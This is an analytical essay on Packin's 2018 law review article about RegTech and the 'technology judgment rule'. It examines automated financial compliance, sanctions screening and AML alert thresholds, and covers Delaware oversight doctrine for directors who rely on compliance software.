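# Nizan Geslevich Packin on RegTech and the "technology judgment rule"

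## What Packin's article says and what it leaves undefined

Compliance is the work a company does to obey the rules that apply to it and to show regulators that it has done so. This work is extensive and expensive in finance, where banks have to hold enough capital, report their losses, check who their customers are and watch payments for signs of crime. Governments added many rules after the 2008 financial crisis, and firms turned to software, commonly called regulatory technology or RegTech, to keep up. An early definition, in the Oxford Business Law Blog's *RegTech and the Future of Financial Regulation* (2016), covers the use of technology for "regulatory monitoring, reporting and compliance". Regulators also have such tools, but questions of liability arise mainly over the ones that firms use.

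Nizan Geslevich Packin is a law professor who has taught at the City University of New York and the University of Haifa. Before that Packin practiced in the banking and corporate recovery groups of Skadden Arps, a large New York law firm, according to the University of Haifa's profile *Nizan Geslevich Packin*. Packin (2018), in *Regtech, Compliance and Technology Judgement Rule*, examined the assumption that RegTech improves compliance in the financial industry. The article runs to 26 pages in a Chicago-Kent Law Review issue on financial technology, and lawyers cite it as 93 Chi.-Kent L. Rev. 193. (The cover sheet has "Judgement"; the heading inside has "Judgment".)

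The words "technology judgment rule" in the title resemble the name of a famous corporate law doctrine, the business judgment rule, which protects company directors from liability for decisions that turn out badly. Courts presume that the directors were honestly trying to serve the company's interests, and whoever sues them must overcome that presumption. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) quotes the principle from a 1924 Delaware case, Robinson v. Pittsburgh Oil Refining. The rule protects directors only if they acted in good faith, on an informed basis and without a personal conflict of interest. An article in Just Security explains that plaintiffs must in effect show gross negligence, and that courts deferred so much to directors because they worried about deterring entrepreneurial risk-taking. If a board studies a merger for months, listens to its advisers,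 approves the deal and loses a fortune, a court applying the rule will review how the directors reached their decision without judging its merits.

Packin's article does not contain the rule that the term "technology judgment rule" suggests, which would be some version of this presumption for decisions that involve technology.

### From FinTech to the limits of RegTech

Packin's thesis is more modest than her article's title. She argues that RegTech is "not a panacea" for the problems of corporate governance, the arrangements by which a company directs and controls itself.

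Packin begins with financial technology (FinTech) in general. Some FinTech companies maintain or improve the systems of existing institutions, and others try to displace those institutions with new ways of doing finance. Much of this part concerns "nonbanks", which offer bank-like services without taking deposits, and regulators' efforts to accommodate them. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed a special charter for FinTech companies. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a "sandbox", where firms could test products in a live market without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences.

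Packin presents RegTech as a response to the volume and cost of regulation. She cites an estimate that the six largest American banks spent $70.2 billion on compliance in 2013, about twice the $34.7 billion they spent in 2007. Software might lower that cost by automating routine tasks. It might also reduce human error, keep a firm up to date with new rules and give compliance staff better information about risk. Regulators could also benefit by seeing risks in much finer detail. Packin quotes Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, who dreamed of following the global flow of funds in nearly real time from a "Star Trek chair".

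Packin gives no figures for the savings or the errors avoided, so the benefits are better read as what RegTech is supposed to do. She also has doubts about the technology even at this stage. She cites research that found that financial reporting gets worse the farther a bank is from its regulator, although electronic communication should have made distance matter much less.

The third part of the article sets out the limits, in five groups:

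1. Firms, vendors and regulators lack common standards and a clear incentive to develop shared solutions, which holds back adoption.
2. Software cannot repair a bad corporate culture, and some businesses build technology to frustrate regulators, which Packin calls anti-RegTech.
3. Opaque programs can get in the way of human judgment in risk management and governance.
4. Outside vendors bring cyber risks, so a financial firm should get input from regulators before it enters a partnership with one.
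5. Expanded regulatory demands, such as more frequent requests for information, have offset many of the savings from automation.

Packin gives these limits very unequal space. Culture gets more than two pages, while vendors and costs get about a paragraph each. The limit concerning human judgment is discussed under the heading "Technology Judgment Rule".

### Section III.C, "Technology Judgment Rule"

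The section, on pages 215 to 217, opens with the claim that technology can "hinder good judgment and human inputs" in decisions about risk and governance. The rest is an argument for that claim.

Packin begins by arguing that large financial firms and the rules that govern them have become so complicated that firms now automate much of their risk management. Regulators reluctantly accepted the industry's heavy reliance on mathematical models, especially for deciding how much capital a bank should hold. But Packin observes that people who debate financial regulation typically overlook the complications of using software for compliance.

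Packin then brings in Langdon Winner, a political scientist who argued that technologies have politics. He meant that the design of a device or system can settle an issue within a community, and that some technologies seem to require, or at least suit, a particular kind of political order. Several of Winner's examples involve deliberate design, such as the broad Paris thoroughfares that Baron Haussmann laid out to prevent a return of the street fighting of 1848. In the example most relevant to Packin's argument, builders shut out people with disabilities through long neglect, without intending to. Packin infers that RegTech is likely to carry its programmers' biases and world-views in the same unplanned way. This argument by analogy is plausible, but the section names no compliance program in which anyone found such a bias.

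The law professor Kenneth Bamberger argued that programmers interpret the law when they turn it into code, and that they may alter it in ways a firm's managers do not fully understand.

The last step of the argument is that compliance programs are often "black boxes", systems whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect. Their owners tend to keep the code secret, and even with access, outsiders would find it hard to work out what data a program gathers, which associations it looks for and what goes into its predictions. Biased or discriminatory results may therefore stay hidden until the harm becomes visible. Secrecy also protects businesses and public bodies from open criticism, and Packin writes that it makes it harder to recognize the importance of human judgment and to "mandate" it in cases that need it.

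This closing remark, which suggests requiring a person to take part in certain decisions, is the closest the section comes to a rule. Packin does not say which decisions those are, who would impose the requirement, or what would happen to a firm that ignored it. The section contains no test for a court to apply and no safe harbor, which is a set of steps that guarantees protection to a firm that follows them. Its footnotes cite works by Bamberger and Winner, as well as a statistician's work on two cultures of modeling, an article on the law of search engines and a chapter on discrimination by learning algorithms, but no court decisions. From page 194 to the end of the article on page 218, Packin never mentions the business judgment rule.

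### Two readings of the name

The connection to the business judgment rule is therefore an inference from the name. The inference is reasonable, since Packin, a former corporate lawyer, is unlikely to have put "judgment rule" in a title without noticing the similarity, but it is less clear what she meant by it.

Packin may have had a rule of deference in mind. Under such a rule, a firm would enjoy a presumption in its favor when its compliance software failed, provided it had chosen the software in good faith, informed itself about how the software worked and had no stake in the vendor. This version is reconstructed from the corporate doctrine, and Packin wrote none of it. It also conflicts with her argument. She complains that opaque software already shields firms from criticism, and the presumption would protect them further. And if managers do not fully understand what a program has done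 to the law, it is unclear what would count as an informed decision to rely on it.

The name can also be read as a warning that software's judgment now rules where people's judgment used to, with "rule" in its everyday sense of being in charge. This reading fits the section far better, from its opening claim to its closing remark about human judgment. It also fits the article's conclusion, where Packin lists "dehumanization" among the problematic effects of RegTech. But she never explains the phrase in this sense either, so if she intended a pun, readers have to notice it themselves.

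Of the two, the text supports the warning much better. A reader could also connect them by contrasting courts, which defer to directors who have exercised their judgment, with firms and regulators, which have slipped into deferring to programs whose judgment nobody has examined. That would explain the title well, but it is a reader's interpretation.

Other authors address the legal question that the title raises. Helleringer and Möslein connect AI to a "heightened information duty" for board members, and a paper on "AI judgment rules" that NYU posted in 2024 starts from the principle that directors must own their decisions. Packin does not discuss Delaware's oversight duty or its reliance defense, both of which already bear on directors whose compliance systems fail.

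### What Packin recommends, and what came later

The article ends with recommendations, but none concerns liability. Packin calls for more transparency, more technical expertise among lawmakers, a "dynamic partnership" between lawmakers and private firms, and an acknowledgment that human judgment matters in the operation of RegTech. Packin uses "lawmakers" loosely, elsewhere in the article including agencies such as the Comptroller of the Currency.

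The list closely resembles one that Bamberger drew up years earlier. Caroline Bradley reviewed Bamberger's article in 2009 for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, and summarized its proposals as greater transparency, better technical expertise for regulators, collaboration between regulators and firms, and recognition of the importance of human judgment. All of these are ways to build better systems before anything goes wrong, and they would give a judge little help in deciding afterwards whether a particular firm had done enough.

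Packin also says that companies must fundamentally change their thinking to get out of what she calls the anti-RegTech "catch-22." They must sincerely intend to build effective programs, and those programs should use insights into human behavior. Good faith is one of the conditions of the business judgment rule, but the sincerity Packin asks for brings a firm no legal protection, and a firm faces no penalty for lacking it.

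In June 2019 Packin discussed the article on Ipse Dixit, a podcast about legal scholarship. Acast's description of the episode, *Nizan Packin on Financial Technology & Regulation*, mentions the meaning of RegTech, the challenges nonbanks pose, the goals of financial regulation and the lessons for policymakers, but not a liability rule.

Of her later work, *Consumer Finance and AI* (2020) comes closest to section III.C. It reports an empirical study of automation bias, the tendency to trust algorithms because people have grown used to relying on them. Americans making financial decisions, including significant investments, preferred the recommendations of algorithms to those of human experts, even after an algorithm had performed poorly or made a mistake. This supports the worry about displaced judgment more firmly than anything in the 2018 section, although the evidence comes from consumers,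 and a trained compliance officer might behave differently. Packin's remedy has also changed. She now recommends second opinions and mandatory auditing of algorithms, and suggests that a second opinion from a different algorithm, built on different data and assumptions, might be more objective than a human one, because people suffer from automation bias themselves. This is somewhat in tension with the earlier hope that human judgment would keep the software in check.

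Packin's other work on RegTech shifted its focus toward regulators. Bagby and Packin (2021), in *RegTech and Predictive Lawmaking*, argue that agencies could use RegTech to shorten "RegLag", the delay between the start of an activity that calls for regulation and an effective response. In their summary of the project on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Closing the "RegLag" Between Prospective Regulated Activity and Regulation* (2020), they repeat some of the 2018 article's cautions, warning that outside vendors may cause problems and that costs will probably rise before they fall. More recently, Packin has spoken in favor of regulatory sandboxes. In the Zicklin School of Business' *High-Wire Act* (2025), she describes these as arrangements in which regulators ask companies to show them what they are building and tell the companies whether it is acceptable. Sandboxes are a more definite version of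 the partnership described in the 2018 article's conclusion.

The publication list on Baruch College's *Nizan Packin* page runs to 2024 and includes the phrase "technology judgment rule" only once, in the title of the 2018 article. The sources consulted contain no later definition of the phrase.

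## Choosing which compliance work to hand to software

Packin does not give courts a test to apply, but her arguments are relevant to decisions a firm makes long before anyone sues it: whether to automate, which tasks to automate, whom to buy the software from and how to set it up.

### Whether automation saves money

Banks usually automate compliance to cut costs. Compliance spending at the six largest US banks roughly doubled between 2007 and 2013, and Packin also cites a 2015 Financial Times estimate that some of the world's largest banks had each added $4 billion a year since the crisis. These increases explain why banks wanted something cheaper, but they don't show that software is cheaper. Packin doubts that it is, given regulators' growing demands. Her evidence is thin, though, and consists mainly of a 2017 news report that regulatory costs could more than double in five years.

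*RegTech*, a later paper by Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues (Journal of Financial Economics, 2024), allows a partial test. It studies American broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves and for customers. After several large Ponzi schemes and the failure of the broker-dealer MF Global, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) amended its Rule 17a-5. From mid-2014, "carrying" broker-dealers, the roughly 5% that hold customers' assets themselves, had to report on their internal controls. They needed systems that could show, at any moment, that they had enough capital and kept customers' assets apart from their own. Other broker-dealers were exempt, so the paper uses them as a comparison group.

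The authors followed both groups from 2010 to 2017 and estimated a model of this form:

outcome = firm effect + district-by-year effect + β × (carrying firm, 2014 or later) + controls + error

The coefficient of interest, β, is the extra change at carrying firms after the amendment. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, and the district-by-year effect removes anything that affected a whole district in a given year. The controls include size because carrying firms tend to be much larger.

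Many carrying firms bought their first enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which joins a firm's financial, reporting and staff records. First-time adoption rose by 16 percentage points more among carrying firms than among the other firms. Carrying firms' IT budgets grew by 24%, and their profit, measured as a percentage of the firm's earlier capital, fell by 14 points, about a third of its average before the amendment. Smaller firms bore most of this. IT budgets rose by nearly 29% outside the largest tenth of firms by headcount, compared with a statistically insignificant 4% in the largest tenth.

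The spending also reduced customer complaints, which the rule did not aim to do. The chance that a carrying firm drew a complaint in a given year fell by 4.4 percentage points, in a sample where the average was about 10%. Most complaints concern problems such as unsuitable advice or unauthorized trades, which have little to do with capital or custody. The authors explain that a firm with good records can cheaply add tools that monitor how its staff treat customers. As an invented example, suppose an ERP system costs $1,000,000, and a monitoring tool that depends on it costs $200,000 and brings in $300,000 of benefit. No firm would spend $1,200,000 on both to gain $300,000, but a firm that has to buy the ERP system anyway will add the tool, because doing so reduces its net loss from $1,000,000 to $900,000.

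At the smaller firms, the growth in IT budgets was more than ten times the damages they avoided through fewer complaints. This is consistent with Packin's doubt but doesn't settle it, because the authors compared firms under a new rule with firms that didn't face it, so their estimates combine the cost of the rule with the cost of the technology. Testing whether software saves money would require a comparison with firms that met the same rule by hand. The savings also leave out reputation, and according to McCombs School of Business' *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too*, the authors did not examine the rule's central purpose, protecting customers. They also couldn't rule out that closer attention from regulators or auditors explains part of the fall in complaints.

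The data end in 2017, and prices may have changed a good deal since then. Ohm (2025) writes about AI and the "vanishing costs" of compliance in *Toward Compliance Zero*. If those costs do vanish, small firms stand to gain most, because a large fixed cost hurt them after 2014. Until someone measures how costs have changed, small firms have more reason than large ones to share Packin's doubt.

### Fixed formats and open principles

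Some compliance work has a right answer that a machine can compute. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls tax software the clearest success of automated compliance so far, and attributes this to computers already being better than people at the task. Illegal tax outcomes still occur, but mostly because people manipulate how real events are sorted into accounting categories, and seldom because the sums are wrong. Much of a bank's regulatory reporting is similar. Software can add up the loans in each column of a fixed-format return. Deciding whether a struggling borrower's loan belongs in the column for healthy loans is harder, and the program will accept whatever answer someone enters.

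Other duties consist almost entirely of the harder question, and Packin relies on Kenneth Bamberger to explain what happens when firms automate them. Bamberger begins with how regulators write financial rules. They often state a principle, such as a duty to manage risk soundly, and leave each firm to work out what it requires. A large firm can't have someone reflect on every transaction, so it asks programmers to build the principle into a system. A conventional program needs conditions that are either met or not met, and by choosing those conditions the programmers turn the principle into a rule. The review of Bamberger's article in Jotwell stresses that this undoes the regulator's preference for a principle.

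Suppose a regulator tells banks to watch for cash deposits that customers have split up to avoid attention. A programmer might flag anyone who makes three deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 in a week. That rule would miss a launderer who makes two such deposits a week and flag a busy restaurant with honest takings, though nobody at the regulator agreed to either result.

The regulator may not know how a rule has been translated into code. Agencies develop rules through public processes, but the translation is done inside a firm or its supplier, by groups of specialists who understand one another imperfectly. Bamberger objects to leaving such choices to "private third-parties invisible to regulators", and concludes that systems built to manage risk become a source of it. Langdon Winner's point about politics in design also applies. His best-known example is the height of the bridges over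 Long Island's parkways, which he linked to segregationist politics. A rule for flagging deposits is a much smaller matter, but it is also political because it determines whom a bank treats as a suspect.

One objection is that firms turned principles into rules long before they had software. A bank with thousands of clerks needs a manual, and the manual contains rules like "three deposits in a week", just as code does. This weakens the claim that code is special, though I would not say it refutes it.

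A clerk can notice that a customer who makes two deposits seems nervous and tell a supervisor. An auditor can read the manual in an afternoon.

Newer tools do more to reduce the secrecy of compliance code than to solve the problem of translating law into it. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) describes a system that turns legal provisions into Python code, which compliance officers can inspect, test and correct. In *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), language models write the code, with separate parts for whether a provision applies, whether the firm has complied and what legal effect follows. Either design would let an outsider trace a result back to a provision if the firm shared the code. But the 2025 paper describes its output as a "structured abstraction" of the law, not a full equivalent. Pasquale (2019) would expect this gap, since he argues in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*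 that code is meant to eliminate the ambiguity and flexibility that legal language depends on.

### Sanctions screening

Sanctions compliance includes both sorts of work. Governments publish lists of people and organizations that firms may not deal with, and screening software checks a firm's customers against those lists. Hackney and Huggins (2023), in *Automating Sanctions Compliance*, judge this comparison of two data sets well suited to automation. Speed is another reason to use software. Australia announced new sanctions on three successive days in February 2022, and the first day's list covered 339 members of Russia's Duma.

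Yet the American cases that Hackney and Huggins collect show several ways that simple matching fails. Cobham Holdings used software that required every word to match, so "Almaz-Antey Telecom" did not trigger an alert for the listed company "Almaz-Antey". Apple's software missed "SIS d.o.o" because Apple's own records had "SIS DOO". Amazon's did not recognize "Yalta, Krimea" as a place in Crimea. At MoneyGram, by contrast, better matching would not have helped, because staff wrongly believed that they did not have to screen federal prisoners who used its payment service and never loaded their names.

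Software that tolerates variant spellings would probably have caught the first two names. It would also have stopped more innocent customers with similar names, so someone has to decide how close a match must be before the software stops a customer. Even the task that looks most mechanical therefore includes a judgment, although the firm makes it once, when it chooses the settings, instead of once per customer.

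Australian law then adds a question with no list to consult. A company that breaches sanctions commits an offense unless it proves that it took "reasonable precautions" and "exercised due diligence", and the statute defines neither phrase. A firm can automate its screening, but it can't use the screening software to decide whether the screening was good enough. Hackney and Huggins conclude that people must keep working with well-calibrated tools. Their cases come from enforcement actions, which are failures by selection, so they reveal how screening breaks down and not how often, or whether clerks with printed lists would have done better. (With lists that change daily, they very likely would not.)

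### Culture and anti-RegTech

Firms build or buy RegTech on the assumption that they want to do what they are supposed to do. Packin asks who decides what that is. The law sets one standard and the company's culture sets another, and a business can hire large teams of advisers, push at the limits of the law and still be fully compliant. Regulators often want more than this. The US Federal Sentencing Guidelines call on organizations to promote a culture that "encourages ethical conduct", and Hackney and Huggins identify a culture of compliance as a goal of Australia's sanctions regime. They warn that a firm may buy software as "window dressing" without changing its daily practice.

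Packin considered whether software might monitor culture by examining e-mails and conversations, but thought in 2018 that the technology might not exist yet. Language models can now read such material easily, so that doubt is out of date. The fall in complaints at broker-dealers also suggests that monitoring can improve conduct. But it works on employees whose managers want to catch them, and does much less when the managers are the problem.

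In that case they may turn to anti-RegTech and build technology to frustrate regulators. Packin names no example, but Volkswagen is a well-documented one from outside finance. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. Its engineers had to understand the test procedure very well to cheat it, so technical skill in compliance is not evidence of good intentions. Packin adds that normally no law prohibits anti-RegTech as such, although using it can break other laws, as it did in Volkswagen's case.

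### Buying from a vendor

Many firms buy their compliance software, and Packin's main worry about this is security. Hackers who can't get into a large company directly may go through a small supplier with weaker defenses. She cites the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which intruders reached through a third party's access. A compliance vendor is an attractive target because it may hold customer data from several banks. Packin's advice to consult regulators first is sensible, particularly since a regulator may have seen the same product fail elsewhere. But she doesn't say what a regulator should ask or whether its lack of objection would count in the firm's favor later.

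Bamberger's argument suggests a second worry, that a bank buying compliance software may also be buying the vendor's programmers' interpretation of the law. Hackney and Huggins observe that screening vendors serve a global market and that American and Australian firms probably use much the same products. One vendor's poor matching rule could therefore cause many firms to miss the same names. A buyer should at least find out which settings the vendor chose and which of them it can change.

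Packin also lists five barriers that keep firms from adopting RegTech. Each firm weighs only its own costs and benefits, so nobody has a clear motive to pay for a shared solution. Nobody has a mandate to set common standards. Regulatory initiatives interact in complicated ways, and data protection rules can stop a financial group from pooling its information. Some regulators still run outdated reporting portals. Regulators' deadlines and demands overlap unevenly, making it hard to design one system that meets them all.

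### Setting the alert threshold

After choosing the tasks and the vendor, a bank still has to configure the software. An anti-money-laundering (AML) program is the set of controls a financial firm must run to detect and report suspected illicit money. The most consequential setting in such a program may be the alert threshold, which determines which transactions the software sends to a human investigator.

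Take an invented bank with 1,000,000 transactions a month, of which 100 are suspicious. It is choosing between two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Suspicious transactions caught | 80 | 60 |
| Share of alerts that are sound | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Missed cases | 20 | 40 |

Raising the threshold halves the investigators' workload and makes each alert 1.5 times as likely to be worth their time, but it also doubles the number of suspicious transactions the software misses. Overall accuracy does not help the bank choose between the thresholds, because a program that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% of transactions correctly, compared with about 99.0% for the software at the lower threshold and 99.5% at the higher one.

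It is better to look at the extra alerts. The lower threshold produces 5,000 more of them and catches 20 more suspicious transactions, one for every 250 extra alerts. If an investigator needs half an hour per alert, each additional catch takes 125 hours of work. Some banks might reasonably decide this is too much, especially if their investigators are so overloaded that they dismiss alerts without properly checking them. Others would say the law requires banks to hire more investigators. The software can't settle this, because the answer depends on how bad it is to miss a case.

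In practice the choice is also harder to see than the table suggests. A real bank does not know that 100 transactions are suspicious. It sees only the alerts and what its investigators conclude about them, so after the change its reports will show fewer alerts and a better hit rate, but not the 20 additional missed cases. If the higher threshold simply drops the lowest-scoring alerts, the bank can look for missed cases by sampling the 5,000 alerts it dropped. A sample of 500 should turn up about two suspicious transactions. Checking all unflagged transactions at random would be nearly hopeless, since only about one in 25,000 is suspicious.

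The alerts would look the same whether a programmer at the vendor set the threshold as a default, a manager with a backlog to clear chose it, or a compliance officer chose it after comparing the two columns. Pasquale argues that automated judgments need particular people who are responsible for explaining them. Here that would take little more than a page listing the thresholds the bank considered, the missed cases it expected at each, its reasons, who approved the change and a date for reviewing it. Directors and regulators may want that page if they later ask why the bank missed a payment. Without it, the bank may be unable to tell them whether anyone weighed the 20 extra missed cases or just wanted a shorter queue.

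## Judging directors who relied on compliance software

Suppose the bank's software misses a large laundering scheme and the bank has to pay for it. Shareholders may then sue the directors on the bank's behalf (a derivative suit) to make them repay the loss. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have decided most of the leading cases.

These suits are hard to win. Shareholders normally have to ask the board to sue first. They can skip this step only if asking would be futile, for example because at least half the directors face a substantial threat of liability themselves. Delaware also lets a company's charter release directors from damages for carelessness, and many charters do. A charter can't release them from liability for bad faith, so shareholders usually have to show bad faith.

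### Designing a system and deciding to break the law

The oversight duty comes from the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, pleaded guilty to mail fraud after an investigation into payments for patient referrals, and later agreed to pay private insurers $98.5 million. Its shareholders claimed the directors had failed to monitor the company. Chancellor William Allen found no substantial evidence against the directors and approved a settlement that made modest changes to the company's compliance practices.

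Allen nevertheless wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has an information and reporting system they consider adequate. How detailed the system should be "is a question of business judgment", and no sensible system will prevent every violation. A court would therefore normally let a board choose between two screening products or two alert thresholds. But Allen distinguished decisions from "unconsidered inaction", and a board that never thought about its monitoring has made no judgment to which a court could defer.

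Directors get no such latitude to break the law. In 2011 the same court considered claims against the directors of Massey Energy, a coal company with a long record of safety violations, after an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. The court said that directors cannot be loyal to a Delaware corporation while knowingly having it seek profit illegally. According to Skadden's *Caremark Developments* (2024), Delaware courts now separate claims about business risk from "Massey claims", which are about violations of law.

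Laster (2023), another judge of that court, confirmed both points in *Ontario Provincial Council of Carpenters' Pension Trust Fund v. Walton*, a case about Walmart's opioid sales. He allowed shareholders to proceed with their claim that directors and officers had knowingly put profit ahead of a settlement with the Drug Enforcement Administration. Reynolds (2023) reports in *Chancery sets out reasons why DEA pact dispenser duty charges passed* that the business judgment rule does not shield such a choice. Yet Laster also described the steps a company takes to comply as "inherently and ultimately business decisions", which the rule generally protects.

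The bank's higher threshold could be either kind of decision. Directors who accept 20 more missed cases a month so that investigators can check the remaining alerts properly have made a judgment about design. If they know that the law requires the bank to investigate the dropped alerts and drop them anyway to save on staff, they have decided to break the law.

Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, would expect more of a board even when it is only designing a system. In *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, Langenbucher (2024) argues that compliance decisions require much fuller information than ordinary business decisions. A board may launch a product on experience and instinct, but a judge would not excuse a bank manager who failed to measure the bank's cybersecurity risks because doing so cost too much, or a company that picked the most convenient reading of a rule when no court had ever adopted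 that reading.

Langenbucher (2025), in *Ownership and Trust*, gives the example of a lender that automates its credit decisions. Choosing the model is a business judgment, but the board may not weigh expected profit against expected lawsuits when deciding whether to use a model that discriminates against a protected group. A drug company may make that trade-off when deciding whether to rely on an AI's predictions about proteins.

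This is good advice for boards, but Langenbucher overstates how strictly Delaware courts review them. She expects "intense judicial review" of compliance decisions built on AI predictions, whereas Allen called the failure-to-monitor claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Langenbucher's account fits German law better, since German courts have sometimes required directors to collect all available information, and directors have to prove that they informed themselves.

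### What an informed board would know

The business judgment rule protects only informed decisions. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found that directors had breached their duties by preparing very poorly for a decision, regardless of its merits. Helleringer and Möslein build on this to propose an "AI judgment rule". They argue that as AI becomes cheaper and more accurate, a board that decides without it may no longer count as reasonably informed. They briefly extend the idea to oversight, where AI could estimate the probability of violations or monitor employees' conduct.

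Despite its name, their rule would give directors one more thing to do before they could claim protection, rather than protecting them itself. They accept limits to the rule, since a board may weigh the cost of information against its value, and AI predicts poorly where there is little relevant past data. Their main illustration of AI's value is Coca-Cola's marketing, which is weak evidence that AI would improve a bank's compliance.

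Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, accepts in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that directors may increasingly benefit from checking a decision with AI, especially when it involves large volumes of data. But in his view, a board should ask whether it has enough reliable information, and a duty to consult everything available may be too prescriptive.

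Bell's question suits the bank, which already has plenty of software. Its directors need to know how many suspicious transactions the software probably misses and whether anyone has checked. They would not learn this from a more advanced program unless somebody tested it too. Still, directors of a Delaware company would rarely have to pay for not knowing, because a badly informed decision breaches the duty of care, and the company's charter can excuse them from damages for that breach.

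### Relying on a program

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers, employees or board committees present to the company. It also covers "any other person" if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care. Compliance software doesn't fit any of these categories because it is neither a person nor a board committee.

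Langenbucher considers treating AI as a tool or as an expert and finds that neither fits. Directors have long used tools such as calculators and spreadsheets, and courts have expected only that a tool meet the market standard and that people use it properly. But directors cannot see which variables drove a black-box AI's prediction, which may rest on a coincidence in old data that no longer holds.

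Human experts make mistakes too, but a director can question them. If she suspects the data doesn't fit her company, an expert can explain whether this would change the conclusion and why. An AI may give no useful answer, or may produce a list of variables and weights that looks convincing while the mistake lies elsewhere.

This argument is strong for systems that learn their own criteria from data, but much weaker for an alert threshold, which a compliance officer can explain to a board in a minute. The comparison with a tool works well enough for monitoring software that applies fixed rules.

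The reliance defense may also cover more than its wording suggests. Directors seldom look at a program's raw output. They usually read a compliance officer's report on it, and they may rely on the officer as an employee. The statute also protects reliance on the company's own records, though Langenbucher omits this when quoting it. A monthly log of alerts might count as such a record.

Pierluigi Matera, a visiting professor at Boston University, writes in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that Delaware law protects good-faith reliance on competent experts and vendors, "but not blind reliance". The defense may give little protection to a board that adopts a system, hands over all supervision of it and never reconsiders.

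German courts also require directors to check for themselves that the advice they receive is plausible. In a 2011 case about an increase in a company's capital, the court said the directors should have done this when they relied on a law firm whose partner sat on their supervisory board. Langenbucher doubts that directors can question an AI in this way, but they can still have someone sample the transactions it did not flag.

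Officers have less protection than directors. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe oversight duties within their own areas of responsibility. Section 141(e) covers only directors, so a compliance officer who raised the threshold could not invoke it.

### Warnings that the monitoring has failed

Software that misses a crime does not put directors in bad faith. As Matera's CLS Blue Sky Blog article explains, a board cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appeared. The directors of AmSouth, a bank, benefited from similar reasoning in Stone v. Ritter (2006). AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties over its failure to report suspicious transactions, yet Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the suit against the directors, because the bank had a reasonable reporting system and no red flags had reached them. (Matera cites Stone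 as a case in which liability turned on a failure to respond to repeated violations, but the directors won.)

A board gets less leeway if it has no way to learn about its company's most serious risks. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor "central compliance risks", and for a bank these surely include money laundering.

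Matera mainly adds a category of warnings about the monitoring itself. Software can become less accurate as customers' behavior changes. Regulators or whistleblowers may raise problems that the software never flagged. A fall in alerts can also be a warning, because the software may have stopped detecting problems. If directors learn that their software is missing cases and do nothing, a court may infer that they consciously disregarded the problem.

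Matera, in *Algorithmic Oversight*, adds "unexplained stability in alert rates" to the list. If stable and falling rates can both be warnings, a board can learn very little from the rate alone and needs to know the reason for it. At the bank, alerts halved because someone raised the threshold. Directors who knew this would have no reason to think the software had broken, but those who didn't should have asked why alerts had fallen.

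### Whether the doctrine needs to change

Matera thinks the existing doctrine is adequate. Directors are still liable only for bad faith, but AI changes the evidence they use to show good faith: minutes of real discussions, periodic reviews, validation tests, and a clear process for reporting problems to the board.

Langenbucher is less satisfied with the rules on expert advice, which assume that directors can discuss the advice with another human being. She argues in a 2024 essay that the law needs a new theory of decision-making before anyone revises those rules. *Ownership and Trust* still rejects a ban on black-box AI and proposes that courts consider how much discretion the law allows on a subject and how much of the decision the board made itself.

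Courts defer to directors partly because directors make their own decisions and know more about the business than judges do. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that both assumptions weaken when an opaque system supplies the central judgment. They would keep the business judgment rule, but they find deference defensible only where software informs human judgment and does not replace it.

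Their argument undermines one justification for deference but not others. Allen also defended deference because he thought judges and juries were "ill-equipped" to second-guess directors. That reason still applies here, since a judge would understand an opaque model no better than the board did. Allen added that shareholders who want better judgment can elect different directors.

Montagnani and Passador are more persuasive about paperwork. They borrow Michael Power's phrase "rituals of verification" for audits that replace judgment with documents. This is awkward for Matera, since most of the evidence he recommends is documentary, and for Montagnani and Passador themselves, who recommend audit trails and records of deliberation. A court could reduce the problem by looking for signs that a review made a difference, such as a threshold the committee rejected or a test it sent back.

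Bell's doubts concern Australian statutes, and mainly directors' own use of generative AI. Australian directors may delegate their powers only to persons. The law protects their reliance on advice only if they make an "independent assessment" of it, which is difficult when nobody can reconstruct its reasoning. Australia's business judgment rule requires directors to rationally believe that a decision serves the company, and Bell finds it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopted a bot's recommendation could invoke the rule.

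Bell made this point in a lecture, so it doesn't bind any court. But he and Matera could both be right. On current authority, Australian directors have to prove the elements of their business judgment defense, so they may lose if they relied on an output that nobody can explain. In Delaware, the shareholders would still have to prove bad faith.

### The bank with a record and without one

Suppose the bank's compliance officer compares both thresholds, samples the alerts that the higher one would drop, and tells the board's risk committee how many more cases the bank will probably miss. The committee decides that overloaded investigators are the greater danger. It approves the change for six months and records its reasons. The directors have made a judgment about design, knew its main drawback, and relied on an employee who had tested the software. Unless they ignored later warnings, a suit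 against them would almost certainly fail.

Shareholders could quote the record's estimate of missed cases as proof that the directors knowingly accepted violations. Whether that argument succeeds depends on what the law required the bank to investigate, so the committee should get legal advice on that point before it approves the change.

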